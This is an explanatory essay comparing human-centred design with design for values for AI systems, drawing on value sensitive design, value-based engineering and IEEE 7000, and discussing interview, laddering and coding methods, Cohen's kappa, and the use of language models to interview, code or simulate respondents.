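Aizenberg and van den Hoven propose taking the values at the top of the hierarchy for AI from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. They treat the rights as moral and social values and set aside their legal interpretation, so a design based on them may go further than the law requires. They acknowledge that other cultures and political systems may choose different values.

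Dignity is at the root of the hierarchy of values. Freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life come next, each for the sake of dignity. Below these are values more familiar from discussions of AI: privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and safety. One value can support several others. Privacy, for instance, serves both freedom and equality because exposed personal data can lead to unjustified preferential treatment. At the lower levels, stakeholders specify the values for each context through repeated conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

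Aizenberg and van den Hoven make "dignity" specific enough to guide design by using the philosopher Moshe Halbertal's account of how people violate it. People can humiliate someone, which includes taking away her say in how others see her. They can treat her merely as a replaceable means to an end. Or they can reject what she has to contribute and make her superfluous.

Software that assesses employees shows how a value can lead to requirements. Aizenberg and van den Hoven argue that if staff cannot contest the results, they can score well only by conforming to the algorithm's criteria for a good employee. The claims handler would have to keep typing even when it didn't help with the claim. To respect her freedom, the system therefore has to be transparent enough to give her reasons she can understand. She also needs an effective way to contest them, with the burden of proof on the organisation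 that runs the system. In the insurance office, the requirements could be that she can see and dispute every label on her timeline, and that a disputed label stays out of her record until the manager has shown that it is right.

The roadmap also includes a way to decide how much of an activity a machine should take over. The team separates the goal of the activity from what people gain by doing it together. A care robot could lift a patient from bed safely, at the correct angle and speed. When a human carer does the lifting, the two also build a relationship, which makes the patient more likely to be honest about symptoms and to take the prescribed medicine. Likewise, a manager could read about a backlog on a dashboard, but if he asks a worker about it in person, he may also learn that the worker has a sore wrist.

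Stakeholders may find that none of the proposed systems satisfies an important norm. Aizenberg and van den Hoven say this can prompt a team to invent something better, but they warn against assuming that the solution must be some form of AI. If no suitable design exists, the hierarchy shows which norms, values and ultimately rights the system would violate, and the responsible conclusion is that introducing AI there would be harmful. They compare this with the certification standards that cars, bridges and home appliances must meet.

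The comparison with certification slightly overstates the roadmap's power, because a regulator can keep an unsafe car off the road. The roadmap would give the insurance team written grounds for refusing to build the timeline, but the company could still hire someone else to build it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven leave open who should choose the stakeholders, how to assess whether they agree, and whether an outside body should certify the process. They present a plan and call for case studies to test it.

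### Value-based engineering

Engineers in large organisations usually want a procedure with named roles and documents, and value-based engineering supplies one. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, call value sensitive design the main predecessor of value-based engineering. They claim to extend it by using ethical theories to find values, spelling out how values become system requirements, and calling on companies to base their whole innovation process on values.

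Design for values begins with a description of the planned system, its context and its stakeholders. The description also covers outside suppliers, because a company that stores health data with a careless cloud provider will lose its patients' trust even if it protects its own computers well. Developers of general-purpose technology, such as image recognition, may object that they can't know the context. Spiekermann and Winkler answer that the analysis should start, at the latest, when someone trains the system for a known industry or applies it there.

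In the exploration phase that follows, the team collects values, groups them and sets priorities. Stakeholders answer three questions, each from a different ethical theory. Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences, so the first question is what good and bad effects the system could have on everyone concerned. Virtue ethics is about character, so the second is what widespread use would do to people's habits and personality. The third question, from duty ethics, is which values each person would want everyone to protect as a universal law. Because all three theories belong to the Western canon, the method also requires a question from a philosophical tradition of the region where the system will run.

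Spiekermann and Winkler tried the questions on a start-up that offered video consultations with a general practitioner, who could then recommend a highly rated specialist. Its business plan listed 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. Stakeholder representatives came up with 253 possible positive effects on values and 214 negative ones. They worried that doctors who rated one another would become competitive and dishonest, and that patients would lie on screen to get a sick note. They also saw that shy patients might welcome a consultation at a distance. The utilitarian question produced the most ideas and the virtue question the most original ones. (*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, a later study, also concludes that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on a technology.)

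The 12 and the 467 are not directly comparable, because the first counts values and the second counts individual effects. After several days of sorting, the 467 effects became 14 clusters, each around one core value, which is only slightly more than 12. The gain is in the content, which includes concerns that a business plan is unlikely to mention, such as greed among doctors. The case also comes from the method's own developers, who used only the three Western questions, and a longer list of concerns does not by itself make a better product.

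The sorting gives much influence to one person, whom Spiekermann and Winkler call the value expert. The start-up's core values were those that came up most often. Since frequent values can overshadow more essential ones, the expert should also use her own judgement and then check the result with the stakeholders. Company leaders help set the priorities, partly to prevent later disputes among engineers, and should support only values they would publicly endorse. The start-up's chief executive chose equality, so that rich and poor patients would have the same access to good specialists.

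The method then breaks a core value into what Spiekermann and Winkler call value qualities, the specific ways people experience it. For equality, one concern was that a doctor might take less care over a patient without insurance. Engineers can support equality only indirectly, by building a value disposition, a technical or organisational feature that makes the value possible. Here, the system could hide the patient's insurance status from the doctor. The result resembles a short values hierarchy, with equality at the top, equal care below it, and the requirement to leave insurance status off the doctor's screen at the bottom.

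In the design phase, the team turns all the values it has prioritised into requirements. It uses a quick iterative process where the risks are low and a slower risk assessment, with more documentation, where they are high.

The three ethical theories don't all have to be right, or even compatible, to work as prompts, because a theory can draw attention to a harm even if it is wrong about what makes the harm bad. The method's philosophical foundation is more contentious. Spiekermann and Winkler follow the German philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values exist independently of anyone's opinion and form a natural order from lower to higher. They rely on that order to settle conflicts between values, so a team that doubts it will need another way to settle them.

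### The standard, and who uses it

The engineers' association IEEE published a standardised form of the method, IEEE 7000-2021, in September 2021. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group and wrote the first drafts. IEEE (2021) describes the standard as a set of processes that organisations of any size and type can use to trace ethical values from a system's first concept through to its design. The organisation explores the concept and context, elicits and ranks values with the help of the ethical theories, and derives "ethical value requirements". It then turns these into system requirements by analysing risks.

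ISO adopted the text through a fast-track procedure and released it in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. IEEE still listed its own version as active in March 2026.

Uptake is harder to judge, since companies need not announce that they use a standard. The most visible uptake is in Austria, where the national standards body began certifying individuals in the method in July 2024. That October, the City of Vienna announced that it would apply the method to its citizens' web portal. In 2025 a European Defence Agency white paper recommended value-based engineering for the design of all systems. These are signs of institutional interest, but they don't measure the method's effect on finished products.

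The standard is voluntary, and following it does not establish that a system is legal. According to ISO's catalogue entry, it also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy, which limits its use for building AI. A team could follow every process, record that the timeline must treat older and younger staff fairly, and trace that requirement back to the value of equality, but it would still have to work out how to train a model that meets the requirement.

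## How do the two approaches differ, and does it change the result?

A team could follow either approach in the insurance office and end up with many of the same requirements. In both, designers study the setting, talk to the people concerned and revise their prototypes. The table compares what each approach emphasises, though real projects often combine elements of both.

| | Human-centred design | Design for values |
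|---|---|---|
| Starting point | What people are trying to do, and in what setting | Values of moral importance |
| People considered | Users first, then other stakeholders | Direct and indirect stakeholders from the outset |
| What the team does with a stated need | Looks for the goal behind it and derives a requirement | Looks for the value behind it and judges whether that value deserves support |
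| Source of authority | Evidence about users, weighed against business objectives | Moral reasons, informed by what stakeholders say |
| Output | A description of the context, user requirements and a tested design | Requirements linked to norms and values, and a design that meets them |
| Test of success | People reach their goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction | Meeting the requirements counts as respecting the values |
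| Grounds for not building | Mostly practical: the system meets no real need, or people cannot use it | Also moral: every available design violates an important norm |

The most important difference is probably that human-centred design counts a need because somebody has it, while design for values also requires the team to give a reason for meeting it. The two approaches lead to different results when many people want something they shouldn't get, or when the people who stand to lose don't complain.

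Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, argue that designers can express every need as a value but can't capture every value as a need. They think a method built on needs can only make up for what people lack, whereas values include what people strive for and want to protect. This criticism is fair if a need is something like "know which form to fill in". It is less convincing if designers keep asking why until they reach themes such as protection or autonomy, as van der Bijl-Brouwer and Dorst recommend. Human-centred designers can then find most of the same concerns as design for values would, although they still have no procedure for deciding which deserve support.

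### Advising students on their courses

Aizenberg and van den Hoven give the example of a university that wants to automate its advice to students on choosing courses. An algorithm would produce a personalised curriculum plan, as an experienced counsellor normally does in a one-to-one meeting. Aizenberg and van den Hoven don't apply human-centred design to this case, so the following version is invented.

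Suppose a human-centred team sits in on thirty advising sessions and interviews students and counsellors. It finds that when registration is about to close, students wait three weeks for an appointment, and counsellors spend most of the half-hour checking prerequisites. One student will graduate a year late because nobody told her that a compulsory statistics course ran only in autumn.

The team concludes that students need to know, before registration closes, which courses will let them finish on time. It requires that the planner never recommend a course whose prerequisites the student lacks, and that it give a reason for each recommendation. It also requires that nine in ten students be able to make a valid plan within fifteen minutes. Students try a prototype, the team fixes the confusing screens, and the planner passes its tests. Students can now get a correct plan at midnight, and most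 of them like the planner. The university decides that it needs fewer counsellors.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven analyse the case as they do the care robot, by separating the goal of an activity from its practice. Filippo Santoni de Sio and his colleagues call this the "Nature-of-Activities" approach. The goal of advising is to recommend courses that fit the student's specialisation, past courses and grades. The practice is an informal relationship between two people, in which the counsellor can help the student discover interests outside her comfort zone and support her when she is anxious.

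They value this practice because of what a university is for. In their view, a university's supreme value is the pursuit of knowledge through communities of learning and scholarship, which need trust and open communication. A university that treats advising purely as delivering correct plans misunderstands part of its purpose.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven stop before writing requirements for the system. A team continuing their analysis might adopt the norm that every first-year student should have a counsellor who knows her. It could then require that the algorithm check the rules and draft a plan before the meeting, that the student and counsellor discuss the draft, and that the university keep the saved hours for advising.

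Both versions include a planner that checks prerequisites and explains its recommendations, and much of the code could be identical. In this illustration, the human-centred team treats the meeting as a bottleneck, while the design-for-values team treats it as part of what the university offers. Someone who compared only the software might miss this difference. Aizenberg and van den Hoven count social arrangements as design requirements alongside technical ones, and ISO allows organisational changes in a specification, so either team could write the meeting into its requirements.

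The algorithm might also differ. A planner that learns from past records will tend to recommend courses in which similar students got good grades. A history student who would have loved linguistics may never see it on her list. She won't complain about a course she never considered, and she might report in a survey that she is satisfied. A team that cared about intellectual exploration could require the planner to suggest at least one course in an unfamiliar field and explain why it might interest her.

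### How secure is the distinction?

The goal and the practice are harder to separate than the analysis suggests. A student who trusts her counsellor may admit that she is failing mathematics because she works nights. This changes which plan is good for her, so their relationship also serves the goal. A human-centred team might discover this without any theory about the purpose of universities if it followed students for two years instead of testing whether their plans were valid on the day.

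The practice may also be much worse than its description. If each counsellor has nine hundred students and ten minutes for each, students have little companionship to lose. Some counsellors may steer women away from physics, and some students may find it easier to admit their confusion to a machine. Aizenberg and van den Hoven describe advising as it ought to be, so a team should watch real sessions, as the human-centred team has already done, before it decides to protect the practice.

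The human-centred team may also have found that students value their relationship with a counsellor. In an interview, a student might say that her counsellor was the first person at the university to ask what she enjoyed. People often mention what they value without any special interview technique. The human-centred team could record a need for support, keep the meetings with counsellors and build exactly the same system as the team designing for values.

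The reasons would still differ, which could matter later. Suppose that after two years most students say they would rather skip the meeting. The human-centred team would have good evidence that the need has gone, although it could look for a deeper one. The team designing for values would also have to ask whether the students are giving up something that the university ought to provide. It might well decide that they aren't, because a thirty-five-year-old part-time student with two children may know better than the university whether she needs a counsellor, and respect for her autonomy is also a moral reason to let her skip the meeting.

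The two approaches may also differ in how they treat indirect stakeholders. If the planner rarely recommends linguistics, the linguistics department may shrink until it can no longer offer the subject. The human-centred team could conform to ISO's standard without deriving any requirements from the department's needs. Design for values takes indirect stakeholders into account more reliably, provided that somebody identifies them.

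Finally, if the university insisted on replacing every counsellor, members of either team could refuse on grounds of professional conscience. The team designing for values could also refuse on the basis of its method, because the proposal violates a norm it has written down. Aizenberg and van den Hoven would prefer the team to look first for a better division of labour, because they think people and AI together can sometimes meet stakeholders' needs and values better than either could alone.

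### What users wanted and what designers intended

The student-advising case shows how the results could differ, but it isn't evidence that they do. In *Making Values Explicit During the Design Process*, Steen and van de Poel (2012) reconstructed a real research project whose team developed and evaluated a series of telecommunication, multimedia and gaming applications in close cooperation with potential users. Steen and van de Poel looked at where the values the designers intended to support differed from those the users aspired to.

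They point out that design always serves some values, but that these often stay implicit. They recommend discussing them openly and using methods from value sensitive design to improve the match between designers and users. Their study is good evidence that involving users closely doesn't guarantee such a match. But because it reconstructs a single project and has no comparison group, it can't show how much an explicit discussion would have helped.

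Design for values is also meant to achieve more than a better match, since the makers and players of an addictive game may want exactly the same thing.

### An experiment with ethical theories

Bednar and Spiekermann come closer to a controlled comparison. Over two semesters, 71 master's students in information systems each planned one of three products. Twelve worked on an app that organises bicycle couriers and 24 on a smart teddy bear for children. The other 35 worked in 18 teams on a telemedicine system. This was a start-up's real product, and the company's chief executive presented it to them.

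The students first had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning. They then drew up a product roadmap, a plan of the features a product should gain over time, based on technological developments, competitors and what they presumed users needed. Several weeks later, after six hours on ethical theory, they analysed the same product using the utilitarian, virtue and duty questions from value-based engineering. They named the value behind each entry and proposed features to address it.

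Bednar and Spiekermann counted an idea in the second task only if the same student or team had not already mentioned it. The averages treat each telemedicine team as one participant. On average, a roadmap contained 5.4 ideas connected with values, and the ethical analysis added 17.8. Roadmaps mentioned an average of 2.3 stakeholder groups, and the ethical analysis added 4.9. No roadmap mentioned any harms, but the ethical analyses contained ten on average, including exhausted couriers and children whose creativity suffers from constant play with a digital toy.

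The kinds of values also changed. Technical values such as ease of use and security made up 62 per cent of the value ideas in the roadmaps but only 5 per cent of those in the ethical analyses. Values that concern individuals, such as free time and control, rose from 19 to 51 per cent. The students thought little about the environment in either task, even though a smart teddy bear eventually becomes electronic waste.

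The most serious weakness is that only the second task asked for harms. A student who has to list harms will list some, so the difference between none and ten is little evidence about the effect of ethical theory. More than half of the new value ideas, 9.3 of the 17.8, came from the utilitarian exercise, which amounts to listing the good and bad effects on everyone concerned. A human-centred team could make the same list without mentioning utilitarianism. To isolate the effect of the theories, the experiment would have needed a group that listed benefits and harms without having studied any ethical theory.

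The result for virtue ethics may be more interesting, because few planners would think to ask how a product affects people's character. The virtue ethics exercise uncovered 44 of the 47 virtues that the students identified across the three products, but it was also the only one in which students were asked for virtues.

Bednar and Spiekermann also measured originality. For each person, they took the share of participants who had mentioned each of that person's ideas, averaged these shares and subtracted the result from one. If someone's three ideas had occurred to 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the participants, the average would be 0.6 and the score 0.4. The mean score was 0.30 for the roadmaps and 0.60 for the ethical analyses. Part of this difference probably comes from the way they counted. Students who had already put an obvious idea such as security in their roadmap got no credit for repeating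 it, so their second score was based on rarer ideas.

All the students did the tasks in the same order, so they had had more time to think about the product by the time they began the ethical analysis. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge this and advise caution with their statistical tests, although the differences were highly significant. They also accept that students may differ from experienced product managers, and welcome research that measures creativity in other ways, such as by giving more weight to how useful the ideas are. Spiekermann helped develop value-based engineering, so an independent replication would be valuable.

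The main problem with using Bednar and Spiekermann's results to compare design for values with human-centred design is the baseline, roadmapping. The students who drew up roadmaps presumed what users needed, whereas a human-centred team would have asked the users. Bednar and Spiekermann chose roadmapping because companies use it widely, and they don't claim to have made a comparison with a method that involves users. Their results support adding questions about harms and stakeholders to ordinary product planning, but don't show that design for values finds more than a competent human-centred study would.

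Identifying a harm may also have little effect on the decision to build. *Bridging ethics and technology design* (Bednar, 2023) reports that participants stayed optimistic about the product and largely ignored critical arguments they had written themselves. This weakens one of the main reasons to use design for values. A university team could list "students lose a person they trust" as a harm and still recommend replacing the counsellors.

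None of these studies is a controlled comparison of human-centred design and design for values on an AI system. For such a comparison, researchers could give the advising brief to a few dozen teams, assign each team one of the approaches at random, and allow every team the same time and access to students. Judges who didn't know which approach a team had followed could then assess the designs. Building some of the planners and seeing what happened to the students would be better still, but it would be expensive and take years.

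### Combining the approaches

The lack of a direct comparison matters less to a team that uses both approaches, and several proposals combine them. Bednar and Spiekermann suggest "value-based roadmapping", in which a team sketches a product in the usual way, reviews it with the ethical questions and preferably repeats the cycle. The team has to consider the values it finds but doesn't have to build all of them into the product. This would be easy to introduce in a company that already uses roadmaps. However, the ethical review starts from a product somebody already wants to build, so the team is unlikely to conclude that it shouldn't be built.

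Aizenberg and van den Hoven combine value sensitive design with participatory design, which provides two practices that address this problem. The first is to postpone the obvious technical solution so that people who might otherwise have no voice can propose alternatives. At the university, students might suggest a clearer course handbook or more counsellors in the weeks before registration closes. The second is to notice when participants fall silent. If the students stop talking whenever the head of advising joins the meeting, the team should find out why before it records that nobody objected.

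Value-sensitive algorithm design is one process for building AI that combines the two approaches in more detail. The team first learns about stakeholders' goals and values and uses them to choose several possible algorithms. It then builds a prototype of each, tries them out in the community and refines them in response to feedback. The final evaluation covers accuracy, acceptance by stakeholders and effects on the community. The university could compare a planner that predicts grades with one that only checks the rules, and might find that students trust the simpler one more. The process offers much less guidance on identifying the stakeholders.

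Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel's process for AI starts from published lists of values and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, then adds values from the stakeholders. Starting from published sources helps the team catch values that its interviewees don't mention. Microsoft's HAX Workbook, a planning tool for teams that build AI products, relies on the company's principles for responsible AI. A team picks a principle, considers how it could benefit or harm users, and writes requirements. The workbook is simple to follow, but a team using it could easily miss a value that Microsoft left out, such as companionship between student and counsellor.

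Many of these processes concentrate on the early stages of a project and offer less guidance on preserving a value while engineers train and test the model. The evidence for them comes mostly from conceptual case studies. Pouwels and van Turnhout's students also had trouble judging their own features. A combined process should therefore include a check on the finished features. For the course planner, the team could measure how many students produce a valid plan within fifteen minutes, and ask first-year students at the end of term whether they know anyone at the university they would go to if they were struggling.

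## How do interviews turn what people say into values?

A university can ask students whether they would miss their counsellors, but few will answer in terms of values. In *Elicitation of situated values*, Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues (2011) describe an employee who says it is important to her that she can work at home. When an interviewer asks why, she says she likes to decide for herself whether to travel to the office. Further questions show that she wants to govern herself. The interviewer has good grounds for writing down "autonomy" only after learning this.

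Pommeranz and colleagues call a value "situated" when it guides someone in a particular context. An elderly woman in a nursing home may value her privacy in general and still give some of it up for a system that detects when she falls. If a designer asked her to rank privacy against safety in the abstract, the designer would learn little about whether she wants that system in her bedroom.

### "Is it all right?" and "Why?"

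Practitioners of value sensitive design therefore ask about specific features of a technology. Their interviews are semi-structured, so the interviewer prepares the main questions but can follow up on what the person says. In the insurance office, the interviewer would typically open with "Is it all right or not all right for your manager to see when you pause?" and then ask "Why?" The second question matters more because two people can both say "not all right" for different reasons.

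The interviewer can also describe two opposing views and ask which is closer to the person's own. For example, the interviewer might say that some colleagues like the timeline because it proves they are working, while others feel watched. This makes an unpopular opinion easier to admit, but it also gives people reasons they might not have thought of.

Interviewers can also vary one property of the system in small steps. Munson and colleagues asked people how comfortable they would be with searching public records by state, then by city, neighbourhood, home address and name. In the insurance office, the steps could run from a weekly total for the whole building to a minute-by-minute record for one person. Knowing where a claims handler starts to object helps the developers set figures they would otherwise have to guess, such as teams of eight and pauses of ten minutes.

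Laddering, in which an interviewer repeatedly asks "why", comes from consumer research and is also used by some human-centred designers. It assumes that people choose a product's attributes for the consequences they bring, and care about those consequences because of their personal values. *Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory*, a review of the technique, quotes a definition of laddering as a way to show how consumers connect a product's attributes with themselves.

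In the strictest version, set out for agricultural research in CGIAR's *User guide to means end chain analysis*, interviewers may ask farmers only which option they prefer and why it is important to them. Since the farmers answer in their own words, they can mention motives that the researchers had not thought of. The researchers then combine the individual chains into a map of how the farmers as a group value a product.

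Laddering is slow. Aalto University's *Contextual Laddering* says a typical interview takes 60 to 75 minutes, and warns that the method requires a skilled interviewer and produces data that are hard to analyse. By the fourth "why", people are probably more likely to give a reason that isn't their real one. Almost any complaint will also lead to health, freedom or happiness if the interviewer keeps asking why, and a developer can't do much with "happiness". It is probably best to stop while the answer still rules out some version of the design.

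The chain can also end in a goal rather than a value. Pommeranz and colleagues point out that failing to achieve a goal is not wrong in itself, whereas violating a value can be. If the claims handler's goal is to finish by five, a tool that slows her down is a nuisance. An interviewer who isn't sure whether an answer is a goal or a value could ask whether it would be wrong for the tool to treat a colleague the same way.

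### Giving people something to react to

People find it hard to have an opinion about a system that doesn't exist yet, so interviewers often bring prompts. One such prompt is a value scenario, a short story about the system in use, written to bring out the values at stake. It usually covers indirect stakeholders as well as users, and the long-term effects of widespread use. Researchers can write the stories themselves or ask participants to write them. Woelfer and colleagues had homeless young people write scenarios about mobile phones and safety, to learn what the young people considered important.

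Physical mock-ups serve the same purpose. Denning and colleagues wanted to know how patients with implanted heart devices felt about different ways of securing the devices against tampering. They showed the patients a medical bracelet printed with a password, and a tattoo that encoded the password as a barcode. A patient who has never thought about computer security can still say whether she would wear a tattoo. The researchers kept the mock-ups rough so that the designs would seem open to change.

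Another tool is a set of 32 cards made for value sensitive design. Each card has a title, an evocative picture and a short exercise on a theme such as indirect stakeholders or how people might repurpose a technology.

All of these prompts steer the conversation to some extent. If the scenario ends with a manager sacking someone because of the timeline, the claims handlers will talk about unfair dismissal. An interviewer can reduce this effect by asking for people's own views first and then using at least two scenarios that end differently.

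### One sentence, three values

The claims handler said, "I don't want my manager to see when I pause." We can't tell from this alone which value she holds. The table gives three invented answers to "Why?", with the code and theme an analyst might assign to each. A code is a short label for an excerpt, and a theme is a pattern that connects codes across interviews.

| Her answer | Code | Theme | Value | Requirement it would support |
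|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I take tablets at eleven and three. He'd soon work out that something's wrong with me." | Pauses reveal illness | Personal matters become visible at work | Privacy | Show pauses only in team totals |
| "I know how to handle a claim. Next he'd be telling me when to have a break." | Manager sets the pace | Running one's own working day | Autonomy | Set no targets for breaks and send no reminders |
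| "I get the hard claims. I have to sit and think, and on his chart I'd look lazy." | Thinking looks like idleness | Judged by a measure that doesn't fit the work | Fair treatment | Count thinking time as work and allow for difficult claims |

The interviewer can test an interpretation by asking about a changed version of the tool. Suppose the manager saw nothing, but the software prompted staff to get back to work after five minutes. Someone who cared only about hiding her illness could accept this, but someone who wanted to set her own pace could not. If the chart instead adjusted for the difficulty of each claim, the fairness complaint would mostly disappear and the other two would remain. If the claims handler rejects both versions, she probably holds more than one of these values, and the analyst should record them all.

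### From the recording to the named value

Suppose she gives the third answer, about hard claims. The team records and transcribes the interview. An analyst marks the answer as an excerpt and gives it the code "thinking looks like idleness", which stays close to what she said. In other interviews, one colleague complains that reading a medical report would count as a pause, and another makes the same complaint about phone calls.

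The analyst groups these codes under the theme "judged by a measure that doesn't fit the work". This is thematic analysis, looking for patterns of meaning across a whole set of interviews. Finally, the analyst names the value, in this case fair treatment.

Information can get lost at every step. A transcript leaves out a shrug or a long silence, and Steen's team left the carers' tears out of its report. An excerpt may omit the question that prompted it. The last step, from theme to value, is the most open to dispute, because an analyst could reasonably file the same theme under dignity instead of fair treatment, or treat it as a technical complaint about accuracy. A team can partly protect itself by keeping the excerpts attached to the value, so that anyone can see what "fair treatment" is based on.

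Teams often write their codes into a manual. In value sensitive design, each entry normally has a label, a definition and up to three sample answers. Batya Friedman and her colleagues wrote a 36-page manual for their interviews about webcams overlooking a public plaza. Their privacy category covered a person's claim to determine what others learn about her, and included anonymity and control.

A manual therefore already contains a conception of each value. A claims handler who says she would happily share her timeline with a colleague of her choice seems not to care much about privacy if the manual defines it as secrecy, but her remark is a clear example of valuing privacy if the manual defines it as control.

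*How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) shows how a team can build a set of codes gradually. The team interviewed 18 designers, and two researchers independently coded two of the transcripts without any prepared categories. One drafted a codebook from the results, and they tried it on two more transcripts before refining it. Four researchers then coded all 18 interviews, with one person coding each transcript and another flagging anything they read differently. They settled disagreements by discussion.

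Coders who discuss their disagreements can correct a careless reading, but one can also give in because another is more senior or more stubborn. Readers see only the consensus unless the team also reports how often its coders disagreed before the discussion.

### Cohen's kappa

The usual statistic for this is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the coders' agreement for the amount they would reach by chance:

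kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read the same 100 excerpts from the insurance office and decide whether each expresses a concern about privacy. They agree on "yes" for 40 excerpts and "no" for another 40. They disagree about the other 20, and each coder says "yes" to 10 of them. Observed agreement is therefore 80 out of 100, or 0.80.

Each coder said "yes" 50 times, 40 times with the other coder and 10 times alone. If they had given those answers at random, both would have said "yes" to a quarter of the excerpts (0.5 × 0.5) and both "no" to another quarter. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the coders achieved 60 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. This is "moderate" on the widely used Landis and Koch scale, though its cutoffs are only conventions.

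The adjustment matters most for rare codes. Suppose only a few excerpts concern fair treatment. Both coders say "yes" to 5 excerpts and "no" to 85, and each coder alone says "yes" to another 5. They now agree on 90 per cent of the excerpts, more than before. But two people who nearly always say "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Chance agreement here is 0.82, so kappa falls to 0.44.

Kappa measures whether coders apply a label consistently. It can't establish that the speaker holds the value. If the manual told coders to file every mention of a manager under privacy, two obedient coders could reach a perfect 1.0 while misreading the woman with the hard claims. To check the reading itself, the team would have to go back to her, tell her what it had concluded and ask whether that was what she meant. (Whether designers must then act on the value is a separate question.)

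Researchers who use reflexive thematic analysis don't aim for this kind of consistency. They treat the analyst's interpretation as part of the method, and disclose who the analyst is instead of reporting a kappa. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study Korean Christians. Kwon, who led the analysis, writes that he is Catholic and has limited experience of communal practice in Korean Christian communities. This is useful to know because "community" is one of the four values the team reported.

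### Should the interviewer bring a list of values?

Early work in value sensitive design included a list of values that technology often affects, such as privacy, autonomy, trust and accountability. Researchers can use such a list to write interview questions and to code the answers. Le Dantec and colleagues (2009) objected that researchers who start from a ready-made list impose its categories on people's lives. They wanted researchers to begin with local circumstances and discover what people there care about.

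Kwon and colleagues' study of prayer shows what a list of values might miss. Eight people kept diaries about their prayers for two weeks and gave interviews before and after. From the diaries and interviews, the researchers derived four values: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community. Serenity is close to "calmness", which appears on the best-known list in value sensitive design. But authenticity, which here means a genuine connection to the divine, has no obvious equivalent on that list.

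Authenticity mattered most. The researchers designed four imaginary AI systems to assist with prayer and showed storyboards of them to 21 Korean Christians. Participants often felt that the mere presence of AI made prayer less authentic, especially when the AI took too much control. Kwon and colleagues conclude that not using AI can be a legitimate design choice. An interviewer who asked only about privacy, trust and accountability could have collected useful material on data protection but missed the main objection. The groups were small and came from one religious tradition, and the researchers don't claim to have found what everyone values in prayer.

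The reply to Le Dantec and colleagues is that people have trouble naming their values unaided. Pommeranz and colleagues quote Le Dantec's own team on the "inherent difficulty in talking about values". A list can give people words for something they already feel. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, see both sides of this. They note that people who work without a list can come up with their own values without bias from it, yet they handed participants a list of common healthcare values to help them express their thoughts. (They tried this in workshops on an app for lung patients, having rejected interviews partly because interviews don't let people exchange opinions.)

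There is some evidence that this kind of support helps. For *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) held four workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers, who matched values from a list to cards about building AI. Illustrative examples and open-ended cues helped them understand the values. But the participants had technical training and discussed values in general, so the result is little evidence of whether a list helps a claims handler describe her own.

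Even with a list of ten values to choose from, 16 of the 18 designers had trouble turning the one they picked into anything concrete. Each had 20 minutes to sketch an AI tool for designers that embodied the value, with help from a chatbot or image generator, followed by a 45-minute interview. One wanted to support creativity but couldn't say what that meant for an interface. Another also began with creativity and realised, after several attempts to explain it to ChatGPT, that they meant the ability to connect distant ideas.

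Most of the designers chose efficiency. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues suspect that the AI tools designers routinely use had narrowed their imagination. The task may also explain the choice, since it was to design a tool that supports designers at work, where efficiency is an obvious thing to want. One participant chose it because of tight deadlines and badly allocated resources at the studio. The study had no group without AI tools, so it can't separate these explanations.

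Its most useful finding for interviewers is that the designers recognised potential harms more easily than they could describe what fulfilling a value would look like. One felt that the AI offered users "the appearance of choice without real agency", but couldn't explain exactly why this was wrong. If stakeholders are similar, as the claims handler's opening complaint suggests, an interviewer should learn more by asking what would be wrong with a system than by asking which values it should promote.

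Le Dantec and colleagues seem right that interviews should start with open questions, though people may need help later, as their critics argue. An interviewer can bring out a list of values near the end to check for anything the person forgot. The analyst should mark which values came up only after the list appeared. If "sustainability" comes up in nineteen interviews out of twenty, but always after people have seen the list, that is much weaker evidence than three people raising it themselves.

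### Language models as interviewers, coders and respondents

Because an hour-long interview and a day of coding are a lot of work, researchers have begun to use language models for parts of it. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer hold two-hour conversations with 1,052 Americans about their lives, with follow-up questions that depended on the answers. This shows that a model can carry out long interviews on a scale few research teams could manage, but not that it will stop at the third "why" when a fourth would be unproductive.

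The setting can also affect how openly people speak. If the insurance company ran the interviews, the claims handler would be giving her opinion of one piece of software to another that records her. She might be franker with a machine than with her manager's consultant, or she might assume that her manager would read the transcript. The company would have to decide who can read it before it could reasonably expect her to mention her tablets.

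A team can calculate kappa between a model and a human coder just as it would for two people. Agreement between two runs of the same model is much less informative, since both may make the same mistake. If the model suggests codes first, the human coder may also defer to it. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues found that 13 of their 18 designers accepted AI suggestions too early, because the suggestions sounded expert and seemed to fit the value they had chosen. Those designers were generating ideas, not analysing interviews, but a tired analyst could easily accept a plausible label such as "privacy" too early as well. It would be safer for the human to code a sample before seeing the model's codes.

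Park and colleagues went further and simulated the respondents. They gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person and had it answer survey questions as that person. The model matched people's answers to a large social survey 85 per cent as accurately as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is impressive, but each simulation still depended on an interview, so the method extends interviewing more than it replaces it.

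Simulations based only on a description, such as "a 52-year-old claims handler", use much less information about the person. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. They found that the models tend to misportray groups and understate the differences within them. This is a serious fault for value elicitation, because the three claims handlers in the table might have the same age, job and employer, and such a description would not distinguish them.

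In *Simulacrum of Stories*, Kapania and colleagues (2025) had 19 qualitative researchers interview a model that played a research participant. The researchers were surprised at first by how similar its stories were to those they had heard from real people. As the conversations went on, they found the answers lacked depth and context. They also objected that a simulation removes participants' consent and their say in how others represent them.

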